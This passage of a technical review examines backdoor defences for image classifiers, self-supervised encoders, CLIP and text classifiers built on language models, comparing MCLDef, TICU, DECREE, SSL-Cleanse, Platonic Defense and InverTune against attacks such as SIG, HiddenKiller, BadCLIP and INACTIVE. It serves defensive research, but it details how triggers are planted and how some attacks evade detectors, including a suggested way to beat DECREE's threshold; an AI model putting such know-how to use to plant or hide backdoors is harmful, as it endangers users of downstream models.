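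| ImageNet subset | Trojan patch | 98.21 | 1.26 | 0.84 | 82.53 | 74.32 | 83.37 |
| ImageNet subset | "Blend" | 99.26 | 5.89 | 3.58 | 84.32 | 68.84 | 81.89 |

The new loss mainly improves clean accuracy. MCLDef has the higher clean accuracy in all eleven rows, by as much as 13 points, but the lower ASR in only eight. Outside CIFAR-10, the two methods remove the backdoor about equally well.

This advantage probably comes from the fixed model, which learned its features from the whole training set. A feature vector also contains far more information about an image than a label does. Training on labels with a small sample can degrade what a model has learned, even without a trigger. Fine-tuning on the clean images alone lowered the GTSRB models' accuracy by between 4.7 and 6 points. MCLDef instead trains the model to reproduce features that already worked.

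That argument concerns only the positive pair. Yue and colleagues didn't report results for a version with only the positive pair at 5% clean data, so their results don't show whether the negative pair helps.

The study's headline result is that MCLDef reduces ASR by up to 95.79% relative to the next-best defence. The conference version, *Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Elimination* (2023), reports the same figure. It comes from the clean-label patch, where ASR was 0.24% with MCLDef and 5.71% with Neural Cleanse.

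### A small "Blend" and a real wave

The "Blend" trigger on CIFAR-10 was a 3 by 3 patch of random colours in the centre of the image, mixed in at 10%, so the table contains fewer global triggers than it seems to. Yue and colleagues write that they chose it "to better reflect the advantages of our defense method". The GTSRB attack used the same kind of patch. Its mask size is only 0.9, so a search that penalises large masks can easily find it, and fine-tuning on clean images alone lowered its ASR on CIFAR-10 to 2.51%. The two Blend rows don't show how well MCLDef works against overlays that cover the whole image.

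The ImageNet row is more relevant because its trigger was the Hello Kitty cartoon from Chen and colleagues' original blending attack. MCLDef reduced ASR to 3.58% and lost 2.4 points of clean accuracy, compared with 15.5 points for Neural Cleanse's repair. This is MCLDef's best result on what was presumably a global trigger, but it comes from a single model.

The fifth CIFAR-10 trigger, SIG, is global beyond doubt. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption without label poisoning*, introduced it as a wave that the attacker adds to every row and every colour channel:

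v(i, j) = Δ·sin(2πjf/m)

Here i is the row, j the column and m the number of columns. Yue and colleagues used Δ = 20 and f = 6, which adds six faint cycles of vertical stripes and changes no pixel by more than 20 out of 255. SIG is a clean-label attack, meaning the poisoned images keep their correct labels. The network could therefore classify them without the wave, and Barni and colleagues needed many more poisoned images than attacks with false labels do. In their digit experiments, the attack weakened rapidly once fewer than 20% of the target-class images carried the wave.

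MCLDef lowered SIG's ASR to 3.56%, but clean accuracy fell from 84.64% to about 74%. When Yue and colleagues replaced the recovered trigger with the real wave, the ASR fell to zero and clean accuracy was 81.92%. Poor reconstruction of the trigger therefore accounts for about eight of the eleven points lost. For the patch triggers, using the real trigger improved clean accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

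The two experiments with SIG show that the failure comes from the trigger inversion method, which describes every trigger as a mask and a pattern. SIG-triggered images form their own cluster in latent space, and the contrastive repair works well on them if it has the right trigger.

That description doesn't fit SIG. Blending with white brightens dark pixels more than light ones, whereas the wave shifts dark and light pixels equally, so no mask and pattern can reproduce it exactly. Approximating the wave also incurs a large size penalty, because matching it on mid-grey pixels takes mask entries that average about 0.1. The penalty is then about the same as for a 10% overlay.

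It is less clear why a wrong trigger should damage clean accuracy. The recovered pattern may hide or distort part of the picture, in which case the repair trains the model to produce the features of the whole picture from a damaged one. The repair also has no supervised loss to limit the harm to ordinary images, but this can't be the main cause, because Neural Cleanse's repair uses labels and ended with almost the same clean accuracy (73.34%).

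Trigger inversion may not be worth the effort against SIG. Neural attention distillation, a repair method that needs no trigger, reached an ASR of 6.81% with a clean accuracy of 81.79%. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean images, then trains the backdoored model to match that copy's activation patterns.

The ranking depends on random cropping and flipping, however. Without them during the repair, attention distillation left SIG's ASR at 84.32% and Neural Cleanse left it at 50.39%, while MCLDef reached 1.66%. With them during the attacker's training instead, even plain fine-tuning did better than MCLDef:

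| Defence against SIG, attacker trained with cropping and flipping | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.87 | 91.06 |
| Fine-tuning on clean images | 2.59 | 82.86 |
| Neural attention distillation | 1.04 | 84.89 |
| Neural Cleanse | 26.43 | 68.90 |
| MCLDef | 7.92 | 73.27 |

This second setting is more realistic because cropping and flipping are routine. MCLDef loses almost 18 points of clean accuracy there and still has a higher ASR than methods that don't try to recover a trigger.

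### One trigger or many

Recovering the attacker's exact trigger is difficult partly because a backdoored model also responds to other patterns. In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) planted a 3 by 3 trigger and repeated the inversion from different random starting points. The recovered triggers varied widely over a continuous range, and many had a higher ASR than the original. A single recovered trigger may therefore be far from the attacker's.

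MESA trains several generator networks to cover the range of effective triggers. Each generator turns random numbers into triggers. Its loss penalises triggers less effective than a set threshold and rewards variety, so that the generator doesn't keep producing the same pattern. The defender then fine-tunes the model on correctly labelled images that carry many different generated triggers.

Qiao and colleagues tested 51 black-and-white patches on CIFAR-10. Repairing the network with a single recovered trigger left an ASR between 2.4% and 51.4%, depending on the patch, while using the whole range of triggers left it between 1.2% and 5.9%.

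MESA is easy to use in MCLDef because it only has to supply the triggers. For the BadNets patch, it lowered MCLDef's ASR from 2.22% to 1.34% and raised clean accuracy from 82.19% to 82.76%. With the real trigger, ASR was 0.66% and clean accuracy was 83.24%. The gains are small because Neural Cleanse already handles such patches well. MESA requires a rough estimate of the trigger's size, and Yue and colleagues could not apply it to SIG, where a better reconstruction would have mattered most.

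### When the push goes too far

More clean data helped MCLDef only up to a point. When clean images amounted to 1% of the training set, the recovered trigger was poor and clean accuracy dropped. Results were stable between 5% and 10%. At 20%, MCLDef's clean accuracy fell, while fine-tuning, attention distillation and Neural Cleanse all ended above the original model's 83.01%.

Yue and colleagues blame the negative pairs, which keep pushing features apart and eventually deform the clean clusters. The loss supports this explanation, since it rewards movement beyond the clean features. The amount of training probably matters as well. They always trained for 20 passes through the data in batches of 64, which means about 800 updates with 2,500 images and over 3,100 with 10,000. The negative pairs therefore had about four times as many updates in which to push features apart. Training on both amounts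 of data for the same number of updates would show whether the extra data did any harm by itself.

Their remedy, MCLDef+, adds a third stage with a simpler loss:

−sim(z, z_clean)

This has its minimum exactly at the clean features, so it pulls back any features that the second stage has pushed too far. It restored some of the lost clean accuracy while keeping the ASR low. Yue and colleagues recommend it when the defender has more than 10% clean data, and the original MCLDef otherwise.

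Lowering the temperature has a similar drawback. MCLDef has only one negative, so the temperature can't change how the push is divided among negatives and only changes how steep the loss is. At the start of the truck example, the gradient is about six times as strong at τ = 0.1 as at 0.5. In the experiments, lower temperatures reduced the ASR further but sometimes lowered clean accuracy considerably.

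A defender can also use contrastive learning to separate clean and triggered features instead of merging them. *Contrastive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2025) describes a method that stamps a recovered trigger on clean images, then treats pairs of clean images as positive and pairs of a clean and a triggered image as negative. Training on these pairs drives clean and triggered features further apart. The method uses this separation to locate the backdoor, which it removes by deleting the neurons that respond most differently to the two kinds of pair, about 1% of the total. Because the method starts from a recovered trigger, a bad inversion could mislead it too.

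### Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning

*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, November 2026) combines merging with a distribution of triggers in a method for text. It aims to avoid a side effect of gradient ascent, a common repair that trains the model away from the attacker's label on poisoned samples. Lowering the probability of the target class raises that of the others, so a triggered news story once classified as "Sports" may now be classified as "Business", whatever it is about. The ASR is then very low even though the trigger still controls the output.

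Their method, TICU, starts from the poisoned training data. A clustering tool picks out suspicious texts, and TICU looks in them for words, phrases or sentence structures that occur unusually often. These make up the estimated distribution of triggers. For each clean text x, the method draws a trigger, inserts it to get x', and minimises

cross-entropy(y, p) + [KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)] + 0.1·[1 − cos(h(x), h(x'))] + 0.05·‖θ − θ₀‖²

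where p and q are the model's class probabilities for x and x', y is the true label, θ stands for the model's weights and θ₀ for their values before the repair. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If KL(p‖q) is at most 0.02, for example, the trigger can't change the probability of any class by more than 0.1. This holds only for the texts and triggers on which the divergence really is that small.

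Despite its name, TICU has no negative pairs, so it isn't contrastive in the strict sense. Its third term pulls two feature vectors together, like the last stage of MCLDef+, but TICU computes both with the model under repair, whereas MCLDef takes its clean features from the fixed copy. A model that gave every text the same features and the same prediction would fully satisfy TICU's second and third terms, so the supervised loss and the limit on weight changes have to prevent that.

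Chapagain and colleagues tested five language models on film reviews, hate speech and news stories, with three kinds of trigger: rare words, a fixed phrase, and HiddenKiller, which rewrites the whole text in an unusual sentence structure. Their main measure compares the defended model's accuracy on triggered texts with that of a model retrained from scratch on clean data. A small gap means the trigger has little more effect than it would on a model that was never backdoored. TICU had a smaller gap than the best competing method in 30 of the 45 combinations of model, text type and trigger.

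MCLDef did worse on the ASR, which the study calls the label flip rate. By the printed figures, its ASR was lower than that of the same competitors in only 17 of the 45 cases. Its most striking success was with a Llama 2 model attacked with HiddenKiller on film reviews, where its gap was 0.36 points and the competitor's was 12.10, but its ASR was 19.96% and the competitor's was 5.96%. The competitor's gap had a standard deviation of 14 points across the three runs.

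HiddenKiller is the closest counterpart in text to a global trigger, because it changes the whole sentence. After TICU's repair, the average ASR was 38% for HiddenKiller and 9% for rare words. This difference exaggerates the problem, because the rewriting makes a text harder to classify even without a backdoor. The retrained clean models had an accuracy of 74% to 81% on the rewritten texts, against 88% to 96% on texts with an inserted word or phrase. For BERT on hate speech, TICU left an ASR of 48%, but accuracy on the rewritten texts was within 0.12 points of the clean model's, so most of those misclassifications probably have nothing to do with the backdoor. For Mistral on news stories, the ASR was 69% and the accuracy gap was 32 points. TICU clearly failed there, as did the best competitor.

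The pull on the features seems to contribute little. Removing it raised the ASR less than removing the other terms did, which its low weight of 0.1 may partly explain. Removing the limit on weight changes did the most harm. For Qwen2 on news stories with rare-word triggers, it raised the ASR from 9% to 41%. This seems odd, because the limit keeps the model close to its backdoored state, but Chapagain and colleagues believe that it stabilises the training.

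They didn't repeat the repair with the attacker's true triggers, as Yue and colleagues did for images. So it is unclear whether TICU fails on Mistral because the estimated triggers are wrong or because the merging itself is inadequate.

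## DECREE and its successors: finding triggers in encoders without class labels

MCLDef requires a known target class, and Neural Cleanse tries every class. Neither approach works on a self-supervised encoder, which turns an image into a feature vector and has no classes. Many people download such an encoder and train a small classifier on top. An attacker who controls the encoder can choose a target image or caption and train the encoder to give every triggered image nearly the same vector as that target. A classifier built on the encoder inherits the backdoor if one of its classes matches the target.

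The defender could instead build a classifier on the encoder and scan that. Feng, Tao and colleagues tried this in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023), using an encoder whose target was an image of the digit one from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Neural Cleanse gave the SVHN classifier an anomaly index of 2.18, just above its threshold of 2. Classifiers for everyday objects (STL-10) and traffic signs used the same backdoored encoder but scored only 1.23 and 1.49. So this kind of scan works only if the defender guesses the attacker's task. CLIP can also match images directly with captions, which leaves no classifier to scan.

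### DECREE: a pattern that makes images alike

DECREE relies on a side effect of the attack, in which the trigger moves all images into one small area of the latent space. In a clean encoder, 1,024 random CIFAR-10 images had an average cosine similarity of 0.22, which rose to 0.29 when all of them carried the trigger. In a backdoored encoder, it rose from 0.24 to 0.99. A defender can search for this effect without knowing where the area is.

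DECREE describes the trigger with a mask m and a pattern t, as Neural Cleanse does, and looks for the smallest mask that satisfies

(1/N²) Σ cos(E(x'ₚ), E(x'_q)) > 0.99

where E is the encoder, x'ₚ is image p with the candidate trigger, and the sum runs over all pairs p, q in a batch of N images. (The printed formulas define the mask the other way round, so that minimising it would enlarge the trigger. This is presumably a slip in the notation.)

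This objective has only the attractive term of a contrastive loss, since every two triggered images form a positive pair and there are no negatives. An encoder trained on this loss alone could minimize it by giving every image the same vector. DECREE keeps the encoder fixed and searches for a pattern that causes this collapse. The search also has a trivial solution, a mask full of ones, which replaces every image with the same picture and gives a similarity of 1 in any encoder. Only the penalty on mask size rules this out. Since some pattern will always work, the evidence for a backdoor is how small that pattern can be.

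Neural Cleanse compares the masks of different classes, but DECREE has only one mask per encoder, so it uses a fixed threshold. It divides the mask's size by the largest possible size and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1. In one example, a backdoored CLIP encoder scored 0.054 and a clean one scored 0.167.

The recovered pattern can still differ greatly in size from the real trigger. The attacker's trigger for that CLIP encoder was a 24 by 24 white square in a 224 by 224 image, a normalised size of 0.011, and the recovered pattern was more than four times as large. For a CIFAR-10 encoder, the recovered pattern was about half the size of the true 10 by 10 square (0.047 against 0.098). Both recovered patterns were concentrated near the right corner.

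Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders, 333 of them backdoored. Its accuracy was 99.1% when the target came from the traffic signs or STL-10, and 97.7% when it came from SVHN. DECREE wrongly flagged two clean encoders and missed three backdoored ones, whose targets were all captions. The attacker had used several captions for the same word, which spreads the target over several points in latent space. One search takes 15 to 20 seconds on a CIFAR-10 encoder.

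Despite these accuracies, some encoders scored close to the threshold. A clean ImageNet encoder scored 0.111, barely above it, and changing the square from white to green raised the score of backdoored CIFAR-10 encoders from 0.037 to 0.082.

An attacker can also try to prevent the collapse directly. Feng and colleagues added a term to the attack that pushes the vectors of triggered images apart. A moderate push left the ASR at 93.6%, and DECREE still detected the backdoor with a score of 0.084. A stronger push raised the score to 0.140, enough to escape detection, but lowered the ASR to 69.9%.

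They argue that triggered images can hardly be close to the target yet different from each other. But if every triggered image has a cosine similarity of c to the target, the average similarity among them can be as low as c². With c = 0.95 that is about 0.90, well short of the 0.99 that DECREE requires. A better attack might therefore evade the test while giving up less.

DECREE misses some attacks that only poison the training data. In these attacks, the attacker adds the trigger to unlabelled images of the target class, and contrastive training then links the trigger to that class. DECREE missed two such attacks, SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, giving both scores of about 0.23. SSL-Backdoor uses a patch as its trigger, while CTRL, from *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, alters frequencies across the whole image. Feng and colleagues attribute the first miss to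 SSL-Backdoor's low attack success rate, under 10% in their test, and the second to CTRL's global trigger.

### SSL-Cleanse: clusters in place of classes

Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023) designed *SSL-Cleanse* for these two attacks. They point out that the attacker puts the trigger only on target images, so other images with the trigger don't reliably get similar vectors. Even the real trigger might then fall short of DECREE's 0.99 requirement. *SSL-Cleanse* instead looks for a trigger that moves images towards a particular group.

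To find the groups, it passes unlabelled images through the encoder and clusters their vectors with k-means, which needs the number of clusters in advance. SSL-Cleanse tries many numbers and gives each clustering a silhouette score, the average over all images of

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is an image's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. It then plots the scores and picks the point where the curve bends most. On ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes, noise in the scores led this procedure to choose 20 clusters. Averaging neighbouring scores first gave 100 and raised detection accuracy by 30 points, to 80%.

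For each cluster, the method draws an image xᵢ from inside it and an image xⱼ from outside, adds a candidate trigger to xⱼ, and minimises

−cos(f(xᵢ), f(x'ⱼ)) + λ·|m|

where f is the encoder. Like DECREE, this has a pull and a size penalty but no push. A second search replaces |m| with |m·t|, the amount of brightness that the trigger contributes, in order to catch faint global triggers. (If black has the value zero, a black pattern incurs no penalty here however much of the image it covers.) SSL-Cleanse then applies Neural Cleanse's outlier test to both sets of triggers and flags the encoder if any cluster has an unusually small one.

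Across 1,200 encoders, half of them backdoored, SSL-Cleanse's average detection accuracy was 84.2% for CTRL and 78.5% for SSL-Backdoor. CTRL's global trigger was slightly easier to detect than SSL-Backdoor's patch, but the CTRL backdoors were also stronger, with an ASR of 36% to 82% against 32% to 48%. Zheng and colleagues put DECREE's accuracy on such attacks at around 50%, which is no better than guessing. SSL-Cleanse flagged between 8% and 16% of the clean encoders, probably partly because it runs two outlier tests on every encoder, which gives a clean encoder two chances to fail.

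Unlike DECREE, the method also requires one of the clusters to represent the target. If the target is a house number and the defender's images show animals and vehicles, no cluster will represent it.

To remove the backdoor, SSL-Cleanse keeps a fixed copy of the encoder and trains another. It makes two random variants of each image and, half the time, adds a recovered trigger to one of them. The fixed copy processes the variant without the trigger, the trained encoder processes the other, and training makes the two output vectors more similar. This is a form of merging that uses the same kind of fixed reference as MCLDef but no negative pairs.

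The ASR fell below 2% in every test, and clean accuracy dropped by about one point on average. For CTRL on a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10, the ASR fell from 81.8% to 1.2%. On ImageNet-100, it ended between 0.14% and 0.62%, which is about what ordinary mistakes would produce. The repaired encoders misclassify 40% to 51% of clean images there, and if those errors were spread evenly over the other 99 classes, each class would receive about 0.4% to 0.5% of the images.

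Vo, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Inversion Triplet*, present a contrastive method for mitigating backdoors in self-supervised vision encoders. A triplet loss can supply the push that SSL-Cleanse's repair lacks. As an illustration, rather than a description of their loss, let the anchor be the triggered image's vector under repair, the positive its clean vector, and the negative its triggered vector from before the repair. With d as one minus the cosine similarity, the loss is

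max(0, d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + margin)

Suppose the clean and the old triggered vectors have a similarity of 0.2, as in the earlier MCLDef example, and the margin is 0.5. If the anchor moves along the direct path between them, the loss reaches zero when the anchor's similarity to the clean vector is about 0.96. Training stops slightly short of the clean features, whereas MCLDef's loss keeps pushing the anchor past them.

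### INACTIVE: a faint trigger that a size test misses

Global triggers were at first hard to plant in encoders. Feng and colleagues tried a warp as the trigger and got an attack success rate of only 10%. Such triggers tend to resemble the augmentations, the random alterations that contrastive training teaches an encoder to ignore. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* proves that in the extreme case, where the trigger is itself one of the augmentations, a perfectly trained encoder gives the triggered image the same vector as the clean image, so it can't also give it the target's vector.

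The study's attack, INACTIVE, trains a U-Net to add the trigger by recolouring each image. One loss term pushes the recoloured image away from augmented versions of the original in hue, saturation and brightness, while others keep it close to the original. Training also pulls the triggered image's vector towards those of reference images from the target class. The attack success rate (ASR) averaged 99.1% over six pairs of training and downstream datasets. For one pair, removing the first loss term lowered the ASR from 99.6% to 67.8%.

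The table compares DECREE's scores for INACTIVE with those that Feng and colleagues reported for other encoders. DECREE flags anything below 0.1.

| Encoder | Trigger | DECREE score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, CIFAR-10 (three examples) | none | 0.118–0.191 |
| Clean, ImageNet | none | 0.111 |
| Clean, CLIP | none | 0.167 |
| Backdoored, CIFAR-10 (three examples) | 10 × 10 white square | 0.043–0.047 |
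| Backdoored, ImageNet | 24 × 24 white square | 0.053 |
| Backdoored, CLIP, image target | 24 × 24 white square | 0.054 |
| SSL-Backdoor | patch | about 0.23 |
| CTRL | global, frequency | about 0.23 |
| INACTIVE (six encoders) | global, recolouring | 0.15–0.39 |

DECREE missed all six INACTIVE encoders. A threshold above 0.39 would catch them all, but it would also flag every clean encoder in the table, since those all score below 0.2. Neural Cleanse also failed, giving anomaly indices between 0.88 and 1.61 for classifiers built on the six encoders.

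The trigger's faintness can't explain this. INACTIVE's average distortion corresponds to a typical change of about 4 out of 255 per pixel. If a fixed pattern differed from the image by half the brightness range, a mask value of about 0.03 would produce a change of that size. A mask with that value at every pixel would have a normalised size of 0.03, well below DECREE's threshold.

A more likely reason is that INACTIVE changes every image differently, while DECREE and Neural Cleanse both search for one mask and one pattern that work on all images. There may be no small fixed pattern with the same effect as the recolouring, so the search returns a large one.

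Yet the triggered images still cluster in latent space. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence while planting the backdoor in an STL-10 encoder. Between the 10th and 100th passes through the data, the divergence between clean and triggered vectors rose from 12.8 to 19.0, and the divergence between triggered and target vectors fell from 0.50 to 0.002. The study partly attributes the failure of DECREE's search to its stealth terms, which it suggests narrow the gap between triggered and normal data, but in latent space that gap widened. The collapse that DECREE relies on seems to be present, and the search fails because it can't represent the trigger.

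Beatrix, a detector that checks individual inputs for unusual features instead of searching for triggers, also failed against INACTIVE. It was 97.5% accurate on an ordinary patch backdoor in a CIFAR-10 encoder but only 47.6% accurate on INACTIVE. Such a test probably misses triggered inputs whose feature vectors nearly match those of real target images, which is a case of entanglement with the target class.

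The study didn't test SSL-Cleanse, but that method also represents triggers as fixed masks and patterns, so it would probably do poorly too. UNICORN's learned transformation seems better suited to a recolouring. For encoders, however, Wang and colleagues gave UNICORN reference images from the attacker's target class, which a defender wouldn't normally have. SSL-Cleanse's clusters could supply candidate reference images, so the two methods might work well together. In CLIP, a defender can use text descriptions as targets instead, as InverTune does.

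### Comparing the encoder with others

*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares a suspect encoder with trusted ones instead of searching for a trigger. Large encoders trained independently by different groups tend to agree on which images are similar. If the suspect encoder places an image of a truck among cats while two trusted encoders place it among trucks, the mismatch suggests that the image carries a trigger.

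Their method passes each image through the suspect encoder and, by default, two public ones, DINOv2 and the image half of SigLIP2. A small transformer network converts the three vectors to a common form and computes an energy E, which is low when the suspect encoder's vector is similar to the others. It learns this from clean images by noise-contrastive estimation, which trains a model to tell real combinations from artificial ones. Writing z for the suspect encoder's vector, r for the reference vectors of the same image, and r⁻ for those of a different image, the loss is

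−log s(−E(z, r)) − Σ log(1 − s(−E(z, r⁻)))

where s is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability, and the sum runs over the mismatched examples. With an energy of −3 for the matched pair and +2 for a single mismatched one, the loss is 0.05 + 0.13 = 0.18. With both energies at zero it is 1.39. Unlike the losses of DECREE and SSL-Cleanse, this is contrastive in the strict sense, with both positive and negative pairs. But the pairs contain no triggers. They teach the network what agreement between encoders looks like.

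Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how well the ideal energy separates the two kinds of pair. Apart from a term that depends only on the references and cancels out, the ideal energy is −log p(z | r). Its average over matched pairs is the entropy H(z | r), the uncertainty about z that remains once r is known. Over mismatched pairs the average is at least H(z), because r then carries no information about z. The gap is therefore at least

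H(z) − H(z | r)

which is the mutual information between the suspect encoder and the references. The more the encoders have in common, the easier a mismatch is to detect.

The proof covers mismatched clean images, not triggered ones, but a successful backdoor creates a very similar mismatch. If a trigger gives a truck image a cat's vector, the test compares a cat's vector with a truck's references. The more closely an attacker imitates the target class, the more the triggered image resembles the negatives from training. Entanglement with the target class, which hides INACTIVE from Beatrix, should therefore make triggered images easier to detect with this test. Chen and colleagues included CTRL among their attacks, but not INACTIVE.

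The repair method trains a second version of the network to remove random noise from the suspect encoder's vector, using the references. At test time, this second network moves a triggered image's vector back towards one that fits the references. The training is ordinary regression and uses no negative pairs.

Against seven attacks on an ImageNet encoder, the repair lowered the average ASR from 99.2% to 3.4% and raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.6% to 66.5%. Clean accuracy rose slightly, to 77.5%. The energy distinguished triggered inputs from clean ones with an average AUROC of 0.94. Against two attacks on CLIP, the repair lowered the average ASR to zero. *DeDe*, a rival detector that uses a decoder to find triggered inputs, lost most of the clean accuracy in the same comparison.

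The references have to be trustworthy. Chen and colleagues tested a version with four references against an attacker who knew the defence and could also corrupt one or more of the references. With one corrupted, the ASR stayed at zero in three of the four cases but reached 25.7% when that one was SigLIP2. It rose to 70.3% with both SigLIP2 and DINOv2 corrupted, and to 100% with all four.

A defender with two good, trusted encoders may also have little reason to keep the suspect one. Clean accuracy rises slightly after the repair, which suggests that the repair brings in information from the reference encoders, so part of its success may come from replacing the suspect encoder's work. Keeping the suspect encoder makes most sense when other software already depends on its vectors, but every input must then pass through several encoders, and the backdoor stays in the model.

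## InverTune: a contrastive loss for recovering triggers in CLIP

The trigger searches in DECREE and SSL-Cleanse pull images together but have no term that pushes them away from anything. Such a term is easy to add for CLIP, which compares images with text, because every wrong description of an image can serve as a negative. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a backdoor defence for CLIP that uses a contrastive loss to search for the trigger. The defender needs about 50,000 clean images, but no poisoned samples and no knowledge of the attacker's target.

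### Images and captions in one space

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce vectors in the same latent space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained them on 400 million captioned images from the internet. A batch of N images and their captions has N² possible pairings. Training raises the cosine similarity of the N real pairs and lowers that of the N² − N wrong ones. It applies InfoNCE in both directions, matching each image to its caption and each caption to its image. The batch size was 32,768, so each image had 32,767 wrong captions as negatives.

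To classify an image, a user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a mushroom", and picks the class whose text vector is most similar to the image's vector. This takes no further training. CLIP's probability for class y is

p(y | x) = exp(sim(I(x), T(y))/τ) / Σ exp(sim(I(x), T(k))/τ)

where I(x) is the image's vector, T(k) is the text vector for class k, and the sum runs over all classes.

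An attacker can add a backdoor by fine-tuning CLIP on poisoned pairs. In most of their tests, Sun and colleagues took 500,000 captioned images, put a trigger on 0.3% of them, and gave those images captions about mushrooms. For example, training treats a truck image with the trigger and a mushroom caption as a positive pair, so CLIP's contrastive loss creates the backdoor.

The triggered images don't have to resemble photographs of mushrooms for this to work. When Sun and colleagues plotted the image vectors of a backdoored model, the triggered images formed a cluster separate from the real mushroom images. Across three attacks on two versions of CLIP, at most 0.1% of triggered images were nearest to the target class. One of the three attacks was BadCLIP, which optimises a small patch to bring triggered images closer to both the captions and the photographs of the target.

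This is possible because CLIP's classifier compares an image only with texts. In the BadCLIP example, triggered images from nine other classes had an average similarity of 0.24 to the mushroom text and 0.11 to the text for their true class, which is enough to misclassify them. Sun and colleagues expect triggered images in ordinary classifiers to cluster with the target class instead, although Yue and colleagues had found separate clusters there too. For a defender, a separate cluster means the triggered images are less entangled with the target class than in an attack such as INACTIVE.

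### Finding the target class

Neural Cleanse tries every class as the target, but any text can be a class in CLIP, so the list has no natural end. InverTune first looks for a likely target using a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that makes a model misclassify almost any image. The search for this pattern r increases

max sim(I(x + r), T(k)) − sim(I(x + r), T(y))

where y is the image's true class and the maximum runs over all other classes k. Any wrong class will do. Sun and colleagues reason that a backdoor is the easiest route to a wrong answer, so the search should end up at the attacker's target.

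InverTune adds the finished pattern to clean images and picks the class whose share of the predictions rises most. In the BadCLIP model, the number of ImageNet test images classified as "mushroom" rose from 6 to 48,623 out of 50,000. For a warp trigger, the margin was much smaller, with "mushroom" gaining 26.38 percentage points and "agaric", a kind of mushroom, gaining 25.99.

Confusing those two would do little harm. When Sun and colleagues ran the rest of the method on the BadCLIP model with "agaric" as the target, the final ASR was 0.97%, compared with 0.49% for the correct class. The ASR was 49.38% with "maillot", which had the third-largest increase, and 78.88% with "bee", which was chosen at random.

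Sun and colleagues also prove that the perturbation has the same effect as the trigger, assuming that the trigger adds roughly the same vector to every image's representation and that moving in this direction is the easiest way to get a wrong answer. The proof doesn't show that the search for a perturbation can always produce such a vector. Even when the perturbation reveals the target, it is a poor substitute for the trigger. Repairing the models with the perturbation alone left an ASR of 54.33% for BadCLIP and 89.92% for the noise overlay.

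### The contrastive search

With a target class y, InverTune describes the trigger by a mask m and a pattern t, as Neural Cleanse does, and minimises

5·L_align + 0.5·L_emb + L_sim + 0.01·|m|

where

L_align = −log [ exp(sim(I(x'), T(y))/τ) / Σ exp(sim(I(x'), T(k))/τ) ]

L_emb = ‖I(x') − I(x)‖

L_sim = 1 − SSIM(x', x)

Here x' is the image x with the candidate trigger, the temperature τ is 0.07, and L_emb uses vectors scaled to length 1. L_sim preserves the image's appearance, and the last term limits the size of the mask.

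L_align is InfoNCE, a contrastive loss in the strict sense. The triggered image forms a positive pair with the target text and a negative pair with each of the other class texts. The fraction in the loss is also the formula CLIP uses for classification, so apart from the temperature, L_align is the cross-entropy that Neural Cleanse would use on CLIP's classifier. L_align can't push trigger features away from clean features because it contains no clean image. Only L_emb compares the triggered image's vector with the clean image's vector.

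These two terms conflict because a triggered image can't approach the mushroom text without leaving its clean position, but the conflict can be mild. If the image's vector moves straight towards the text, raising their similarity from 0.07 to 0.24 takes a turn of only about 10 degrees. The vector moves a distance of 0.17, compared with 2 between opposite vectors, so it can keep most of the image's content.

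By itself, L_align would keep pulling a triggered image towards the target text long after CLIP classifies the image as a mushroom, because it uses a temperature of 0.07. Suppose there are 1,000 class texts, and the image has a similarity of 0.24 to the target text, 0.11 to its true class and 0.07 to each of the others. At L_align's temperature, the target's share of the softmax total is only about 1%, and the loss is 4.49. At 0.01, the lowest temperature that Radford and colleagues allowed in CLIP's training, the same similarities would give the target more than 99.99%. L_emb limits how far L_align pulls the image.

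However, real triggers move an image's vector much further than necessary. *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured an average distance of 1.17 between clean and triggered vectors in a BadCLIP model. L_emb therefore favours a trigger that disturbs the image less than the attacker's does.

Sun and colleagues tested the terms by removing them one at a time. The search can't train the mask without the mask penalty, so they strengthened that penalty instead. The table gives the recovered trigger's ASR in percent.

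| Trigger | Full search | No contrastive term | No embedding term | No appearance term | Mask penalty × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 83.73 | 0.05 | 86.63 | 90.73 | 48.75 |
| BadEncoder patch | 75.58 | 0.83 | 57.99 | 75.93 | 65.23 |
| BadCLIP patch | 89.72 | 0.01 | 46.86 | 61.52 | 59.86 |
| Noise overlay | 90.21 | 0.02 | 24.97 | 13.83 | 20.02 |
| SIG wave | 76.38 | 0.02 | 10.05 | 7.20 | 12.44 |
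| Warp | 90.81 | 0.04 | 37.33 | 38.34 | 30.06 |

The search fails completely without the contrastive term, but this is little evidence that the loss needs to be contrastive. No other term depends on the target, so the search would also fail if a different loss filled that role and were removed. A better test would keep the pull towards the target text and remove only the push away from the other texts.

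Jindal and colleagues ran a similar comparison for CLIP-Inspector, on models backdoored with a different attack also called BadCLIP. Searching for triggers only by raising the similarity to the target text gave an average ASR of 77.66% across four datasets. Cross-entropy over all the classes, which has the same form as InfoNCE here, reached 81.45%, and a margin loss that pushes away only the most similar wrong class reached 91.09%. The results vary a lot between datasets, so the small gain from cross-entropy is weak evidence that pushing away wrong classes helps. The margin loss resembles InfoNCE at a very low temperature, so a lower temperature might also suit InverTune.

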